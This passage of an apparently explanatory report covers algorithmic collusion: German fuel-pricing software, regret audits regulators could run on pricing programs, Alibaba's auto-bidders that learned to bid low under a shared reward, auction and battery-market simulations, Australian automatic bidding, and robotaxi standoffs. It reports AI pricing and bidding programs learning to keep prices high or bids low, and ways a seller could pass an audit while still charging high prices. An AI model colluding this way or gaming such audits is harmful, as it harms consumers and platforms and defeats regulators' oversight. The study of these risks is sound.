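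The journal version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*) used a revised test, which two of the four economists describe in a summary (Clark and Ershov, 2023, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). The revised test replaced the size of price changes with the station's responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. About 20% of stations passed.

### Separating the software from its buyers

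Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for reasons unrelated to it. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not affect its margin in any other way.

The researchers used the share of a brand's other stations that had already adopted the software as an instrument for a station's own adoption. Head offices negotiate with software suppliers and may subsidise or train their stations, for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station. When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own probability of adopting rose by about 6.5 points. The researchers then estimated how margins varied with the adoption predicted by the instrument.

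The instrument would fail if a brand changed its national pricing strategy when it bought software, because the estimate of the software's effect would then include the effect of the new strategy. As a check, the researchers instead used the availability and quality of local broadband, since cloud software needs a good connection, and got similar but somewhat larger results for individual stations. They also tested the adoption share of an unrelated brand and found no effect, as expected.

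### One adopter and two

The table gives the estimated change in the average margin after adoption, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

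Software can raise margins without affecting competition, for example by predicting demand better. Stations with no local rival should benefit from that too, so Assad and colleagues take the small effect on those stations' margins as evidence that the software worked by weakening competition. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because adopters with competitors gained 0.9 cents on average, which is well inside the range for stations without any.

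The difference between one adopter and two is more persuasive, because better forecasting should help a station whether or not its neighbour has the same tool. But this comparison relies on only about 100 postcodes that ever had two adopters, out of nearly 1,300 with two stations, and the range for them is under 1 cent to more than 5 cents.

The size of the estimated increase has also varied between versions. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper put it at 28% for two adopters. The journal version's figure is 36%, or 3.1 cents, for markets of two or three stations in which all adopted, according to *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (Friberg, 2024), a report for the Swedish Competition Authority.

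### A slow rise

Margins rose gradually after the second station adopted pricing software. In the first six months they were 0.6 cents higher, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. In the next six months they were 1.2 cents higher, a borderline result, and after a year they were 3.9 cents higher. Where only one station had adopted the software, margins stayed flat.

Over the same period, the stations also changed how they reacted to each other. When both stations had adopted the software, the probability that one responded to the other's price cut with its own cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but there was no such increase for price rises. In postcodes without adopters, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10% of days. This undercutting almost disappeared once both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues conclude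 that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival follows at once.

The delay fits learning better than some other explanations. Programs that were bad at competing would probably have charged high prices from the start and lowered them as they improved. In a model by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, faster pricing technology raises prices without learning, and prices should be highest when only one firm has it. Assad and colleagues found no increase when only one firm had the technology.

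But human cartels can also be slow to raise prices. Assad and colleagues cite vitamin producers that took several years to do so in the 1990s. Nine price changes a day are also far too few for Q-learning to work from scratch, so any German programs that did learn to keep prices high must have started from historical data or used a much faster method.

### Software that nobody observed

The researchers did not know which programs the stations used, when they installed them or how much control the owners kept. Sources even disagree about the supplier. The trade magazine named the Danish company a2i Systems, and Harrington (2024) writes that its software "was widely adopted in Germany", but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there.

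A published description of a2i's method gives some idea of how such software works. A neural network predicts the outcome of a price from the station's own prices and sales, competitors' prices, and conditions such as traffic, and the program uses these predictions to help choose a price. The description does not mention deliberately trying prices that look worse, which a Q-learner needs to do to discover that restraint is profitable. Assad and colleagues think the description sounds more like passive learning from past data.

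Friberg points out that many of the German programs may not have learned at all. A fixed rule that matches every price cut can also support high prices, and the standard condition for stable cooperation shows why. Let Π_C be a firm's profit per period while both keep prices high, Π_D its profit in a period when it undercuts, and Π_N its profit after cooperation has collapsed. Keeping prices high is then worthwhile if

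δ ≥ (Π_D − Π_C) / (Π_D − Π_N),

where δ is again the weight on future profit. In Friberg's example the three profits are 3, 5 and 1, so δ must be at least 0.5. Suppose the rival's software now responds sooner and undercutting earns only 4. The threshold falls to one third. If the response is so fast that undercutting earns no more than 3, even a firm that ignores the future has no reason to do it. The slow rise in margins would then reflect how long the owners took to notice this and raise their prices.

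Another possibility is that neighbouring stations bought the same program. The supplier could then have coordinated them, deliberately or not, by using one station's data to set another's prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of fuel-pricing software, because they would need different remedies for separate programs that learn to avoid competing than for a single shared program.

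In a small Swedish comparison, the software is known, and Friberg had the exact dates on which a handful of stations, all in one chain, switched to AI pricing in 2022. They began to change prices much more often and by smaller amounts, and their average margins were somewhat lower than those of similar stations. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, adds that their prices were relatively high during the afternoon peak. This doesn't contradict the German result, in which margins rose only when neighbouring stations both adopted, because too few Swedish stations used AI for that case to be tested.

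### Regret in a four-round example

An auditor who cannot see inside a pricing program can still check whether its prices make sense for a seller acting alone. To do this, the auditor measures regret, which is the extra profit a better rule would have earned in hindsight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the theory.

Suppose a seller pays 1 for each unit and can charge 2, 3 or 4. The table shows how many units it would have sold at each price in four rounds, given what its rivals charged, with the profit in brackets.

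| Round | Price charged | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 (10) | 9 (18) | 4 (12) |
| 2 | 4 | 10 (10) | 7 (14) | 4 (12) |
| 3 | 3 | 9 (9) | 4 (8) | 1 (3) |
| 4 | 3 | 7 (7) | 2 (4) | 1 (3) |

The seller earned 12 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 36. The best of the three fixed prices was 3, which would have earned it 44 if charged in every round. Its "best-in-hindsight" regret is therefore 8, or 2 per round.

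A stricter measure, called calibrated or swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

regret = (1/n) Σ_p max_p′ Σ [u_t(p′) − u_t(p)],

where n is the number of rounds, u_t(p) is the profit from price p in round t, and the inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged p. Replacing 4 with 3 in the first two rounds gains 8, and replacing 3 with 2 in the last two gains 4. The calibrated regret is 12, or 3 per round.

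Sellers can achieve low regret with simple methods, such as choosing prices at random, with higher probabilities for those that would have earned more so far. For k prices, n rounds and a maximum profit of h per round, Hartline gives a bound of 2h√(ln k / n) on this method's expected best-in-hindsight regret. With 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3% of h. A fuel station changing its price nine times a day would need about three years to complete that many rounds. The bound also assumes that the seller learns what every price would have earned, whereas a real seller sees only the sales at the price it posted. General techniques can convert this method into one with low calibrated regret.

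### The audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a test based on calibrated regret in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, which a regulator could run on a live pricing program. The German price records would not be enough for this test because they contain no sales data.

The main difficulty is that a live program's log contains sales only at the prices it posted. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the program choose each price at random and record the probabilities it used. If the program posts a price of 3 with probability 10% and sells 9 units, the auditor records 9/0.1 = 90 for that price. In rounds with a different price, the auditor records 0. Over many rounds these entries average 9, which is the demand at a price of 3. The auditor can use the same log to estimate demand at any other price the program sometimes posts.

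The seller's cost is also unknown, so the auditor calculates the regret for each plausible cost. The seller passes if its regret is low enough for at least one of these costs, after allowing for sampling error. Hartline and colleagues call this "plausible non-collusion".

A seller can pass the test regardless of what its rivals do, which matters because no firm controls its competitors' software. Sellers can also pass when their prices move together for good reasons. Business hotels, for example, can all charge more during the week because each is responding to demand that all of them know about. The data come from the deployed program, so a firm cannot pass by behaving well only under test conditions, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

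If a seller passes the test, its prices are consistent with acting alone, given the information it used and some plausible cost, but they may not be competitive. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can pass with high prices by acting as if its costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. They accept both possibilities because, they argue, current law does not require regulators to work out what sellers are thinking.

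### When the auditor does not know the cost

Uncertainty about a seller's costs can hide a large regret. The seller in the four-round example had a calibrated regret of 3 per round at its true cost of 1. At an assumed cost of 1.5 the regret falls to 1, and at any assumed cost between 2 and 2.5 it is zero, because the seller's high prices would then be the most profitable. An auditor who cannot rule out a cost of 2 therefore has to pass the seller.

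The same thing happens in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Suppose both sellers charge 1.775, the average price the Q-learners reached, when the true cost is 1. Under the demand formula, if the cost were about 1.35, 1.775 would be each seller's best reply to the other charging the same price. A regulator whose cost estimate could be 35% too high would therefore miss the whole price increase.

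*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirms experimentally that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's cost can fail to detect prices above the competitive level. The paper suggests supplementing the audit with a "rule of reason", the antitrust practice of weighing the circumstances of each case. Hartline and colleagues offer another partial remedy for platforms such as Airbnb, where sellers enter their costs into the pricing tool. The auditor could then require low regret at the reported cost.

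Even with public wholesale prices, which seem to make fuel a favourable case, the auditor would need to know a station's cost to within a few percent. The margin increase was about 3 cents a litre, while the wholesale price and fuel tax together came to roughly €1.06 a litre.

The original audit requires a program to give every available price some chance of being chosen, including prices that its owner knows to be poor. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes this requirement with a variant called pessimistic regret, so more programs can be audited. Sellers still have to record their price probabilities, and reducing the amount of data needed remains an open problem.

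### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) shows that banning programs that threaten to punish price cuts would not be enough to keep prices competitive. In its model, one seller uses any algorithm whose average regret, measured against the best fixed price in hindsight, shrinks to zero over time. A second seller then chooses the pricing rule that earns the most against that algorithm. Prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller's rule cannot react to anything the first seller does.

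A small example shows how this can happen. Buyers will pay up to 8, neither seller has any costs, prices are whole numbers, and the cheaper seller makes the sale, with ties split. If the sellers kept undercutting each other, the price would fall to 1 or 2 and neither would earn more than 1 per round. Suppose instead that seller B tosses a coin each round and charges either 4 or 8, whatever seller A does. A could win every round by charging 3, which earns 3, but charging 7 wins half the time and earns 3.5 on average. A low-regret algorithm setting A's price will therefore settle on 7. B then sells at 4 in half the rounds and earns 2 on average, while buyers pay 5.5 on average.

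Neither program contains a threat to punish price cuts. A has learned the best response to B's prices, and B does not use A's prices as an input. The forced-cut test would therefore reveal no punishment, and the CURB penalty would have no effect.

B fails the regret audit. With A at 7, B could have won every round at a price of 6, so replacing both of its prices with 6 would have raised its average profit from 2 to 6. B fails whatever cost is assumed, because every sale it made at 4 would have earned 2 more at 6. A passes, as it should, but auditing only A would leave the high prices in place, so a regulator would have to audit every seller in the market.

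According to Hartline, a rival can exploit pricing algorithms that have only low best-in-hindsight regret, earning more than it could by committing to a fixed pricing rule. Low calibrated regret prevents this. If every seller has vanishing calibrated regret, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices while the others' prices stayed the same.

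In one sense, B still did nothing irrational, because if it had switched to 6, A would soon have learned to charge 5. The audit evaluates B against the prices A actually charged, so it makes no allowance for B anticipating A's response. This standard is demanding, since it comes close to ordering firms to ignore their competitors' reactions. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Stephen Breyer doubted that a court could enforce such an order, though calibrated regret would at least make compliance measurable.

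### Agreements, pooled data and the law

Current competition law does not include regret audits and still depends mainly on contact between firms. In the United States, modern courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they find price-fixing under the Sherman Act. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, as "not in itself unlawful". Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's own decision to adopt pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions.

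RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, faced more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, by Clark and Ershov's count. In its complaint of August 2024, the US Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. A court can examine the landlords' contracts with RealPage and the data flows as evidence of an agreement, but there is no such evidence when separate programs each learn from public prices and their own profits.

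The settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' private information to generate recommendations, and would allow such information in training only if it is at least 12 months old. These data restrictions would not affect independent learners, which have no access to that information.

Two US state laws also focus on shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm" that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another firm to accept the algorithm's recommended prices. The definition includes public data, so two fuel stations using the same pricing software could fall under it, but a violation would require an agreement or coercion. New York's law, in force since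 December 2025, applies only to residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several landlords.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so firms can break it without making a deal if they exchange information that reduces the uncertainty between them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm remains liable for illegal pricing practices when an algorithm sets the prices. Public announcements can also attract scrutiny. The Swedish Competition Authority examined whether fuel chains were coordinating through the prices they published each morning. Two of the chains followed the market leader within about an hour. But Article 101 allows firms to adapt independently to what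 they see their competitors doing, and this includes using a program that tracks public prices and learns on its own.

In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two possible legal changes if evidence emerged that algorithms were making markets more collusive. Firms accused of anti-competitive conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and the companies that supply the software might also be held liable.

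## Automatic bidders in advertising auctions and electricity markets

Bidding programs that collude against a seller push the price down. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, encountered this problem with its own programs. It auctions advertising space on its shopping sites and supplies the software that bids for advertisers. In *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in simulation that programs trained towards a common goal learned to bid low, at the platform's expense. Because Alibaba controlled the bidders, it could change how they learned, whereas rival fuel stations cannot retrain each other's software.

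### Why a shared reward lowers bids

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an advertising space is worth 10 to bidder A and 8 to bidder B. If both bid their true values, A wins and pays the platform 8, so the bidders' joint surplus (the value they win minus what they pay) is 2. If B bids 0 instead, A still wins but pays nothing, so the platform's revenue falls to 0 and the joint surplus rises to 10. This increases B's reward by 8 if B is rewarded for the joint surplus, but not at all if B is rewarded only for its own.

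Alibaba's programs have a slightly different objective. Each tries to win as much value as possible before its advertiser's budget runs out. Payments do not reduce its reward, but they use up the budget, and a program with no budget left has to bid 0. For example, the same space might come up ten times when A has a budget of 16. If B always bids 8, A can afford two wins, worth 20, and B takes the other eight, worth 64, for a total of 84. If B always bids 0, A wins all ten for free and the total is 100. Training B on the total therefore teaches it to bid 0, which cuts the platform's revenue from 16 to 0.

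Wen and colleagues call the total value won "social welfare". This measure ignores payments, so it can rise while the platform's income falls sharply. In a simulation with two bidders, they compared "competitive" training, which rewarded each bidder for its own wins, with "cooperative" training, which rewarded each bidder for the total. When budgets were ample, cooperative pairs reached a welfare of 64, compared with 56 to 58 for competitive pairs, but paid the platform only 26 to 30, compared with 69 to 85.

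When the bidders competed, however, one with 70% of the combined budget won roughly twice as much value as its rival, because it could outbid the rival even for spaces that the rival valued more. Alibaba wanted to keep the better allocation that cooperation produced, but without the low bids.

### Dividing the reward

The first remedy is a compromise between the two kinds of training. Each program receives a share of the total reward, and the share depends on its bid:

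shareᵢ = e^(bᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(bⱼ/τ),

where bᵢ is program i's bid and the sum covers all the bidders. The number τ is called the temperature. When it is close to zero, the highest bidder takes the whole reward, as in competition. When it is very large, everyone gets an equal share whatever they bid, as in full cooperation.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the same two bidders can bid from 0 to 5, as in Alibaba's simulations, and A bids 4. The table gives B's reward from one auction, ignoring budgets.

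| Temperature | B bids 0 and loses | B bids 4 and loses the tie | B bids 5 and wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Very high | 5 | 5 | 4 |

At a temperature of 0.1, B does best by outbidding A, although the space is worth less to B. At a very high temperature, B prefers to lose and has no reason to bid more than 0. At a temperature of 4, which Alibaba used in its main simulations, B still prefers to lose, but its share grows with its bid, so it bids right up to A's level and A has to pay 4.

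Wen and colleagues also derive a condition under which B prefers to lose whatever A bids. This is always so if the space is worth at least twice as much to A. Otherwise, the temperature has to satisfy

τ ≥ (b_min − b_max) / ln(2v_B/v_A − 1),

where v_A and v_B are the two values and b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest bids allowed. (The theorem as printed has this fraction upside down, but the proof leads to the version here.) With values of 10 and 8, the threshold is about 9.8. At a temperature of 4, B would therefore still outbid A if A bid less than about 3.

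### Learning a minimum bid

Programs still gain from saving budget when the reward is divided, and this keeps lowering their bids. Wen and colleagues therefore added a minimum bid during training, which they call a "bidding bar". A program that bids below its bar gets no reward for that auction.

A single fixed bar is hard to choose because it has little effect if it is too low, and if it is too high, programs bid heavily for spaces that are worth more to someone else. So each bidding program has a "bar agent" that learns where to set the bar. Both take the remaining budget, the value of the space and the time left as inputs. The bar agent picks a bar and the bidder picks a bid, but only the bid enters the auction. If the bid reaches the bar, the bidder receives its share of the total reward and the bar agent receives an amount equal to the auction payment. If the bid is below the bar, both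 receive nothing.

The bar agent earns more when payments are high, so it gains by pushing bids up, but it earns nothing if it sets a bar above the bid. In a training episode that Wen and colleagues plotted, the bars stayed below the bids and rose and fell with them.

The bar agents operate only during training. A platform could also raise bids by setting a reserve price, a minimum that applies in the auction itself, but the bidding bar leaves the auction rules unchanged.

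### Offline and live results

Alibaba has millions of advertisers, too many to train a bidding program for each, so Wen and colleagues sorted them into three groups by whether they wanted clicks, purchases or additions to shopping baskets. One policy per group sets an average bid, and each advertiser bids above or below it depending on how much it values the ad space. The three group policies are therefore the programs that learn to compete or cooperate.

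The offline test replayed a sample of auctions logged over six hours in November 2020. Welfare here is the sum of the three groups' scores, each a percentage of the most the group could have won.

| Training | Welfare, equal budgets | Revenue, equal budgets | Welfare, unequal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 104.1 | 86.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Cooperative | 104.3 | 66.9 | 103.0 | 52.9 |
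| Divided reward with bars | 105.3 | 80.6 | 103.4 | 69.0 |

Full cooperation reduced the platform's revenue by 23% when budgets were equal and by 38% when they were unequal. The combined system recovered about two-thirds of the loss with equal budgets and half with unequal ones. With equal budgets, the welfare differences were no larger than the variation between the three training runs, so cooperation brought a clear benefit only when budgets were unequal.

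A separate test with larger budgets isolated the effect of the bars. Revenue was 99.6 without bars and 134.6 with learned bars, while welfare hardly changed. A fixed bar of 4 raised revenue to 164.9 but reduced welfare from 104.0 to 99.3. A fixed bar of 1 produced revenue of 114.3 and welfare of 104.5. The learned bars are therefore a compromise, and a platform that cared mainly about revenue would have chosen the fixed bar of 4.

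The live test ran on 1% of the traffic of Taobao's display advertising system from 30 January to 3 February 2021. Compared with competitive training, the combined system raised welfare by 4.6% and lowered revenue by 3.9%. All three groups of advertisers won more value.

This is field evidence that the system helps advertisers at some cost to the platform, but only indirect evidence about collusion. Alibaba did not put the fully cooperative bidders on the live site, so nobody knows how far their bids would have fallen there or how much of that drop the bars prevented. Revenue can also fall without collusion when different advertisers win. The test lasted only five days, and the published results have no error ranges.

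### Later advertising systems

Another Alibaba team has since dropped the shared reward. In *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (Mou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each program bids a fixed multiple of what a space is worth to it, and the method looks for multiples that form a Nash equilibrium. A program with money left over could usually win more by raising its multiple, so in equilibrium each program either spends its whole budget or reaches a cap on the multiple. The arrangement in which B bids 0 and keeps its budget is therefore not an equilibrium.

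There can be several equilibria, so the method searches for the one with the highest welfare. In a small example with three bidders and ten spaces, Mou and colleagues found two equilibria. All three bidders spent their full budgets in both, so revenue was the same, but welfare was 5.2% higher in one.

In simulations with 1,000 advertisers, they then compared the method with the 2021 system. With a medium penalty for violating the equilibrium condition, welfare was 2% higher and revenue 9% higher. With a weak penalty, welfare rose much further, but revenue fell below that of the 2021 system. Even with the strongest penalty, only 80% of runs met the condition within a 5% tolerance.

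Low bids can apparently also arise without a shared reward. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48 advertisers whose programs had learned from past auction logs. Half used a standard bidding program and the other half a closely related one. In a test where purchases and other conversions were rare, the second group scored 43.9 on a measure that counts conversions and penalises overspending. Its average cost per conversion was 37% below the advertisers' limit, so its bids were fairly low.

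Yang and colleagues suspected that the two similar programs were keeping prices low together. When they raised the platform's minimum price from 80% to 85% of the historical level, the second group's score fell to 25.8. With a program of a different design in that group, the score fell only from 36.0 to 32.0. But their explanation does not fit all of their results. When all 48 advertisers used the second program, their bids should have been even more alike, yet the same increase reduced the score only from 26.6 to 25.8. Yang and colleagues also ran a 13-day live test on the video platform Kuaishou, but it compared the overall performance of two bidding programs and did not test for collusion.

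Low advertising bids can benefit the platform. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), simulated Q-learning sellers choose their product prices and advertising bids. The sellers' joint profit is highest when they bid nothing, whereas the competitive bid is 0.24. Cheaper advertising lowers the sellers' costs, and product prices can be above or below the competitive level. When prices are below it, shoppers buy more, and the platform can gain along with the shoppers and the sellers.

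### First-price and second-price auctions

Most auctioneers cannot retrain the bidders, but they can choose the auction rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two Q-learners that each learned only from its own profit. The item was worth 1 to each bidder, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In second-price auctions, they learned to bid 0.95, the competitive outcome. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, average revenue was only 0.24. The bidders had no memory of earlier auctions, so they could not have learned to punish each other.

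The difference arises after exploration breaks a tie. Two bidders tied at 0.30 in a first-price auction each win half the time and earn 0.35 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. Once the other also bids 0.35, both earn 0.325 on average, which is less than the average they have recorded for 0.30, so they tend to drift back down. A bidder that is winning by a wide margin also learns to lower its bid to just above its rival's. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid towards the loser's.

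Banchio and Skrzypacz ran further simulations to rule out other explanations. Bidders in second-price auctions that started at a low bid of 0.4 raised their bids to the competitive level if they explored enough. Restricting exploration to neighbouring bids, which makes profitable moves equally easy to find under both auction rules, left the results much the same.

First-price auctions also became competitive when the auctioneer told bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. The bidders could then work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once. For example, a bidder no longer overestimates what a bid of 0.30 would earn after its rival has moved to 0.35, because it can calculate that 0.30 would have lost. Bids rose to about 0.9. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager auctions from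 second-price to first-price.

Other remedies were less effective. A reserve price of 0.2 mainly removed the outcomes below 0.2. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but they returned when the bidders gave more weight to future profits.

It is unclear how often real bidders would behave like this. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids but found that they disappeared when the two Q-learners had different settings, or when one bidder used another common learning method. Advertisers on a real exchange probably use a mix of software.

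Some exchanges reported losing revenue after they switched to first-price auctions. Bichler and colleagues show that this can happen without collusion. Companies that bid on advertisers' behalf often aim for the highest return on each dollar spent instead of the highest profit. When these bidders face little competition, second-price auctions bring in more revenue than first-price auctions, even in equilibrium.

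A second-price rule does not protect a platform whose bidders share a reward, and Alibaba's auctions already used a version of it. In theory, deliberate cooperation is easier to sustain under this rule than in a first-price auction, as Banchio and Skrzypacz show for two bidders that take turns to win. The bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and pay only the other's bid of 0.05, while a rival that tried to win out of turn would have to pay 0.95. In a first-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is has to bid low to make a profit, so its rival can outbid it cheaply. The best format therefore depends on whether the auctioneer is more worried about independent learners or an organised group.

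### Simulated battery operators

In electricity markets, the programs usually bid to sell, so collusion raises prices. Battery operators buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The more they store, the smaller the price gap they profit from.

Suppose the price of electricity is 20 + Q at night and 100 − Q in the evening, where Q is the total amount stored. Each unit stored at night and sold in the evening then earns 80 − 2Q. Two operators that each maximise their own profit store 13.3 units each and earn 711 between them. If each stored only 10 units, they would earn 800 between them, while consumers would pay more in the evening. *Storage games* (Balakin and Roger, 2025), a theoretical study, identifies the sensitivity of the price gap to the amount stored as a strong incentive for storage operators to collude tacitly.

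In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin simulated a few companies that each run batteries for a large number of households. Each company used its own Q-learning program, which had access only to past prices and its own payoffs. The programs quickly learned to make profits above the competitive level, which hurt consumers and reduced overall welfare. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls these outcomes only "seemingly collusive" and suggests that, as with the simulated sellers, they could come from incomplete exploration instead of sophisticated strategies.

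Adding a player, possibly run by a regulator, that tried to maximise public welfare made no significant difference. One reason may be that the other operators store less in response. In the example above, if a public operator stores 10 units, the two private operators do best by cutting their combined storage from 26.7 units to 20, which offsets two-thirds of the public contribution.

Two other interventions worked better. In the first, each small battery owner had a separate program instead of sharing one with thousands of others, and the market became more competitive. In the second, a regulated participant such as the grid operator traded in the market while the programs were learning and steered them away from collusive behaviour. Abada and Lambin concede that both may be hard to put into practice. The second also depends on knowing when the programs are learning, which is difficult if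 they keep learning in live use.

*Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, a Harvard thesis, tested interventions in a simpler market and in Abada and Lambin's model. The welfare-maximising player and limits on battery and output capacity failed in both, but a suitable tax or a scheme of rewards and punishments improved welfare. The tax and the scheme change what each program earns, so the programs cannot cancel them out by storing less.

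Collusion can be easier when a power line is full, because distant generators cannot send more electricity through it and the few on the near side face less competition. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports simulated bidders that learned to keep prices above the competitive level, particularly in this situation. The researchers first picked out the market conditions that looked most suspicious and then applied three tests for tacit collusion to those cases, so the results show that such behaviour can arise, but not how common it would be.

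### Automatic bidding in Australia's power market

The field evidence from electricity markets covers the use of bidding software and the conditions for collusion, but does not include a proven case of collusion. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the rules of the National Electricity Market, which supplies most Australians. Its staff studied the risk of algorithmic collusion in that market. The study appeared in September 2025, more than a year after they finished it, according to PYMNTS's *Australia Warned of AI Collusion Risks in Power Market, AEMC Report Finds* (2025).

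Generators in this market offer electricity in ten price bands. They must set the prices the day before but can move quantities between bands until almost the last moment. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand and pays all accepted generators the same price. Since 2021 it has settled the market every five minutes instead of every half hour, so generators compete 288 times a day instead of 48. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023.

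Automatic bidding is already common. An industry report cited by AEMC staff found that 15 technology providers had software in 2021 that could choose and submit bids by itself. One such product, Mosaic, uses machine learning to forecast prices and then calculates the best bids for the coming day. The staff had heard that some companies leave an automatic bidder running overnight with no trader on duty, which breaks the market's rules.

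The staff use made-up bids to describe how collusion might work. If every generator withheld 10% of the quantity in its seven cheapest bands, the market price would rise. Each would risk only a small part of its sales, so it would lose little if the others did not follow. Long-term contracts reduce the incentive to collude, because a generator that has already sold its output at an agreed price gains little from a higher market price. This protection weakens as contracts expire and new ones reflect the higher prices.

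Detecting such behaviour would be difficult. Participants submitted well over a million bids in October 2021, and some batteries change their bids several times within five minutes. Knowing what data a program uses is not enough to tell whether it can learn to collude. A regulator could order a company to retrain its program from scratch and see whether prices changed, but the staff consider this impractical because training is slow and expensive. They suggest labelling bids to show whether a company used AI, and recommend a working group with the competition and energy regulators.

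They also want the market to publish less, for example by delaying the release of past bids and prices. Software can already use the operator's data on network constraints to work out how much competitors will produce for the rest of the day. The opposite remedy worked in the first-price auction simulations, where more information made bidders competitive. Those bidders had no memory and used the information only to correct their estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with memory could use the same information to monitor each other and take turns winning.

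## Robotaxis that block each other

Nobody profits when driverless taxis block a street, whereas sellers and bidders can profit from a bad joint outcome. Each car only needs to get past the others, so their goals are compatible, but they can fail to coordinate who moves first. Bystanders and passengers have recorded several such blockages since late 2025. The companies do not publish what their software was doing at the time, so the recordings are hard to interpret. But researchers have studied a similar problem in simulation, among agents trained by self-play.

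### Standoffs in San Francisco and Austin

On 6 December 2025, a TikTok user filmed three Waymo cars blocking a residential street in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two of the cars seemed to have hit each other, and a third, travelling downhill, could not get through. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two, and that residents could not drive out because the street was a dead end.

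Waymo said the two cars were empty and had "made minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn. Its roadside staff then drove them back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

"Standoff" is a loose description, because the scene began with a small collision and there is no sign that the cars were waiting for each other to give way. The cars belonged to one company and presumably ran the same software, so a clash between two makers' conventions is an unlikely cause. Billy Riggs, a professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told KTVU that engineers can patch the software and update the whole fleet at once.

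In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, faced off in a street in Austin, Texas. Herger (2026) posted a video of the standoff in *First Robotaxi Triell*. The fullest description is in 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a reposted item on a Chinese news portal. The Waymo and the Zoox met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and the Cybercab got caught in the jam. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up and came forward again. The item attributes the jam to three algorithms that cannot negotiate with each other, but it gives no source for this and quotes none of the companies.

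Another Cybercab got stuck in Austin in early November, this time between two Waymos. Its passenger said that one Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab as the other came up behind (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). If the passenger is right, one Waymo's mistake started the jam.

The causes inside the planning software are not public for any of these scenes. A car may have stopped because of clashing conventions, a cautious rule about reversing, a sensor error or a wait for remote staff. It is also unclear how much of each planner is learned.

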